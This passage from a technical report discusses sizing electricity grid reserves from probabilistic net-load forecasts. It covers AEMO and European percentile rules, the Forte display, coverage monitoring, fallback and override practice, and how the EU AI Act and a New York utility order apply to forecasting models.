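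Part of the threshold comes from the forecast uncertainty measure. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2018) based this measure on past errors in forecasts of each region's excess supply, using a chosen confidence level. The guidelines also set upper and lower limits on the measure and treated forecasts more than 72 hours ahead separately. AEMO combines this statistical measure with a fixed engineering rule, as in Belgium. The rule uses the sizes of the largest and second-largest losses that could credibly occur, according to AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines*.

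The wind and solar inputs come from AEMO's forecasting systems. Under its *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), AEMO adjusts those forecasts for network limits and for the capacity that generators declare available. Without these adjustments, a calibrated forecast of the wind could still be wrong about output when a power line is at capacity.

For years, AEMO used a Bayesian belief network, which calculates the probability of an error from linked conditions and ran on an outside vendor's software. In 2024 it switched to a simpler in-house model based on quantile regression (*Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines*, 2024). AEMO also added an input but expected no material change in the results. Anyone proposing a VRNN should expect to be asked what it adds to quantile regression, and tests on power data so far provide only weak evidence of a benefit.

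Australian rules require AEMO to report on the scheme every quarter. The latest report listed in AEMO's *NEM Lack of Reserve Framework Quarterly Reports* covers the three months to 30 June 2026.

### Choosing the percentile

Other European operators use similar targets. A Dutch rule published in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2026), bases automatic reserve partly on the 99.5th percentile of the gap between the one-minute imbalance and its 15-minute average. The grid operator may adjust the result when operating conditions require it, and fallback values apply when technical problems prevent the calculation. *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026* tests percentiles from 50% to 100% for sizing reserve across the Nordic region, using imbalances from 2023 and 2024, and arrives at 99.5%.

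If forecast errors are normally distributed, raising the limit from 99% to 99.5% halves the number of shortfalls but requires about 11% more reserve. Real errors have heavier tails, so the extra reserve would be larger.

### Forte, the VRN3P display

Engineers who can overrule a model need a way to judge it. Kundu and colleagues built a web display called Forte for the VRN3P project's net-load forecasts. It plots actual and forecast net load, with a band showing the 95% interval. Users select the period, the share of solar power, and whether to view forecasts for 15 minutes or 24 hours ahead.

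Weather records often have gaps. Forte fills them with a straight line between the nearest readings and marks the filled points in red. A user who knows the afternoon was hotter than the filled values can drag the points up and rerun the forecast. In a control room, this would be a kind of override, and operators would need to log it like any other.

Forte also lets users test how input errors affect its forecasts. They can add errors of 1% to 30% to temperature, humidity or electricity readings in chosen months, and set whether the errors raise the readings, lower them or do both. A heat map shows how much the average forecast error grows. The model was least sensitive to temperature errors in April and May, and more sensitive in January and July. A planner who expects a cold snap in January could therefore see in advance that the forecast will depend heavily on accurate temperature inputs.

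The noise charts show average error but not coverage, a serious gap for anyone setting reserve. If bad temperature data raise the typical error by 30% and the grey band stays the same width, a band that correctly covered 95% of outcomes would cover only 87%. The heat map would show the larger error but not that the band had become unreliable.

Staff may also mistake the lower edge of the band for the reserve requirement. In the earlier wind example, the lower edge of a 95% interval is 196 MW below the forecast, which leaves a 2.5% chance of a shortfall. An operator with a 0.5% limit on shortages needs 258 MW of reserve, so if it holds only 196 MW, it will be short five times as often as its policy allows. A display for reserve decisions should mark the quantile that the decision uses.

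Kundu and colleagues write that Forte improves users' trust in the model. Their evidence is initial feedback from users, who found the heat map useful for comparing months. They report no experiment on whether Forte improved anyone's decisions. Trust is also a doubtful goal, because the earlier building tests suggest that the project's intervals were too wide. If so, a good display should make users trust those intervals less.

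A fairly inexpensive experiment could test how showing uncertainty affects reserve decisions. Engineers would choose reserve for the same set of past days, with one group seeing only a point forecast, another also seeing the interval, and a third seeing the interval and its recent coverage. The researchers would then add up reserve and shortage costs for each group and compare them with the costs of a rule that always buys the right quantile. If the rule beats all three groups, improving the display should not be the control room's first priority. IEA Wind, an international research programme, has run similar forecasting games, in which players decide how much of an offshore wind farm's output to sell when a storm may shut it down. A game about reserve would need players who know the job and enough rounds for rare shortages to occur.

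### Watching the model in use

Together, the operators' schemes include most of what is needed to use forecast uncertainty safely, but no single scheme includes all of it. A model can lose calibration after passing its tests, so someone has to keep counting how often outcomes fall outside its predicted limits.

Checking such a count monthly can catch gross faults, but smaller ones need a review over a year or more. If failures come in six-hour episodes, as in the earlier example, a correct 99% limit produces about one episode a month. An alarm set at five episodes in 30 days would then go off by mistake in fewer than 1% of months. If the model's spread is 30% too small, the alarm should go off in about three months out of four. But if the true failure rate is 2% instead of 1%, it goes off in only about one month in ten.

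One overall count of how often the limit is exceeded is not enough, because coverage can vary by location. In the British simulation by Van Caelenberg and colleagues, coverage of the 95% wind intervals ranged from 90.5% to 97.3%. The count should also use the model's own limit, not the reserve the operator held, because the minimums in a scheme like Belgium's could hide a bad forecast for years. If the model's figure is 700 MW, the system needs 900 MW and a fixed rule supplies 1,000 MW, the model's error goes unnoticed until a day when its figure is above the fixed one and sets the reserve.

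### Fallbacks, overrides and responsibility

A fallback rule must specify when to switch as well as what value to use. The Belgian and Dutch rules both apply when a technical failure stops the calculation from running. But a neural network that receives a frozen wind reading will usually still run and return a plausible number. It would be safer to also switch to the fallback when inputs are missing or stuck, when the weather lies outside the training data, or when the coverage alarm goes off.

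The choice of fallback number also matters because models are likely to fail in unusual weather. In the earlier example with quiet and unsettled hours, the fixed reserve that kept shortages to 2.5% of all hours would leave the operator short in about 12% of the unsettled hours. A fallback for windy days should therefore be based on forecast errors from windy days, even if that means using a very simple table.

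For each override, staff should record the model's figure, the final figure, the reason and who made the decision. Without the model's figure, nobody can tell later whether the change helped. How often the system used the extra megawatts is a more useful test of added reserve than whether a shortage occurred, since a day without a shortage nearly always makes the addition look wise. At the prices in the earlier example, an extra megawatt pays for itself if the system needs it at least once in 40 hours. Staff who add 100 MW every windy evening and use it once in 200 hours are too cautious, or they assign a higher cost to shortages than the official target implies.

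That target implies a judgement about how serious shortages are, which better forecasting cannot settle. In Belgium, the regulator approves the method along with its 99% target, while NESO refers to its own "risk appetite". In either case, one named person in the organisation should be responsible for the figure and approve any change to it, including unintended ones. Replacing a model can change the actual risk even if the quantile is still labelled 99%, so the old and new models should run side by side for a while before the switch.

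### The rules that apply now

In the European Union, a 2017 electricity regulation is the most direct constraint on a reserve model. Elia's agreement cites it as the source of both minimums, which require reserves to cover at least the largest single loss and 99% of past imbalances. Reserves sized with a VRNN would have to meet these minimums, as with any other method, and the national regulator would have to approve the sizing rules.

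The EU's AI Act may add further duties. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in managing the supply of electricity, and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. It is debatable whether a reserve forecast is a safety component. A model that only advises staff, with fixed minimum reserve levels as a backstop, is less likely to count as one than a model that sets reserve alone. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

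North American reliability standards, by contrast, mostly measure how well an operator keeps its system in balance. Operators can largely choose their own forecasting method, so a poorly calibrated model becomes a compliance problem only once it leads to poor control. A fault in the 99% quantile may not affect control for months, and compliance checks would not reveal it until then.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with common AI governance frameworks. Its concerns include bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The order defines AI broadly enough to cover any machine-based system that makes predictions to serve human goals, so a utility's net-load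 forecast would count, whether it came from a VRNN or from quantile regression. However, the order as reported is addressed to utilities, while the state's grid operator sets New York's reserve requirements.
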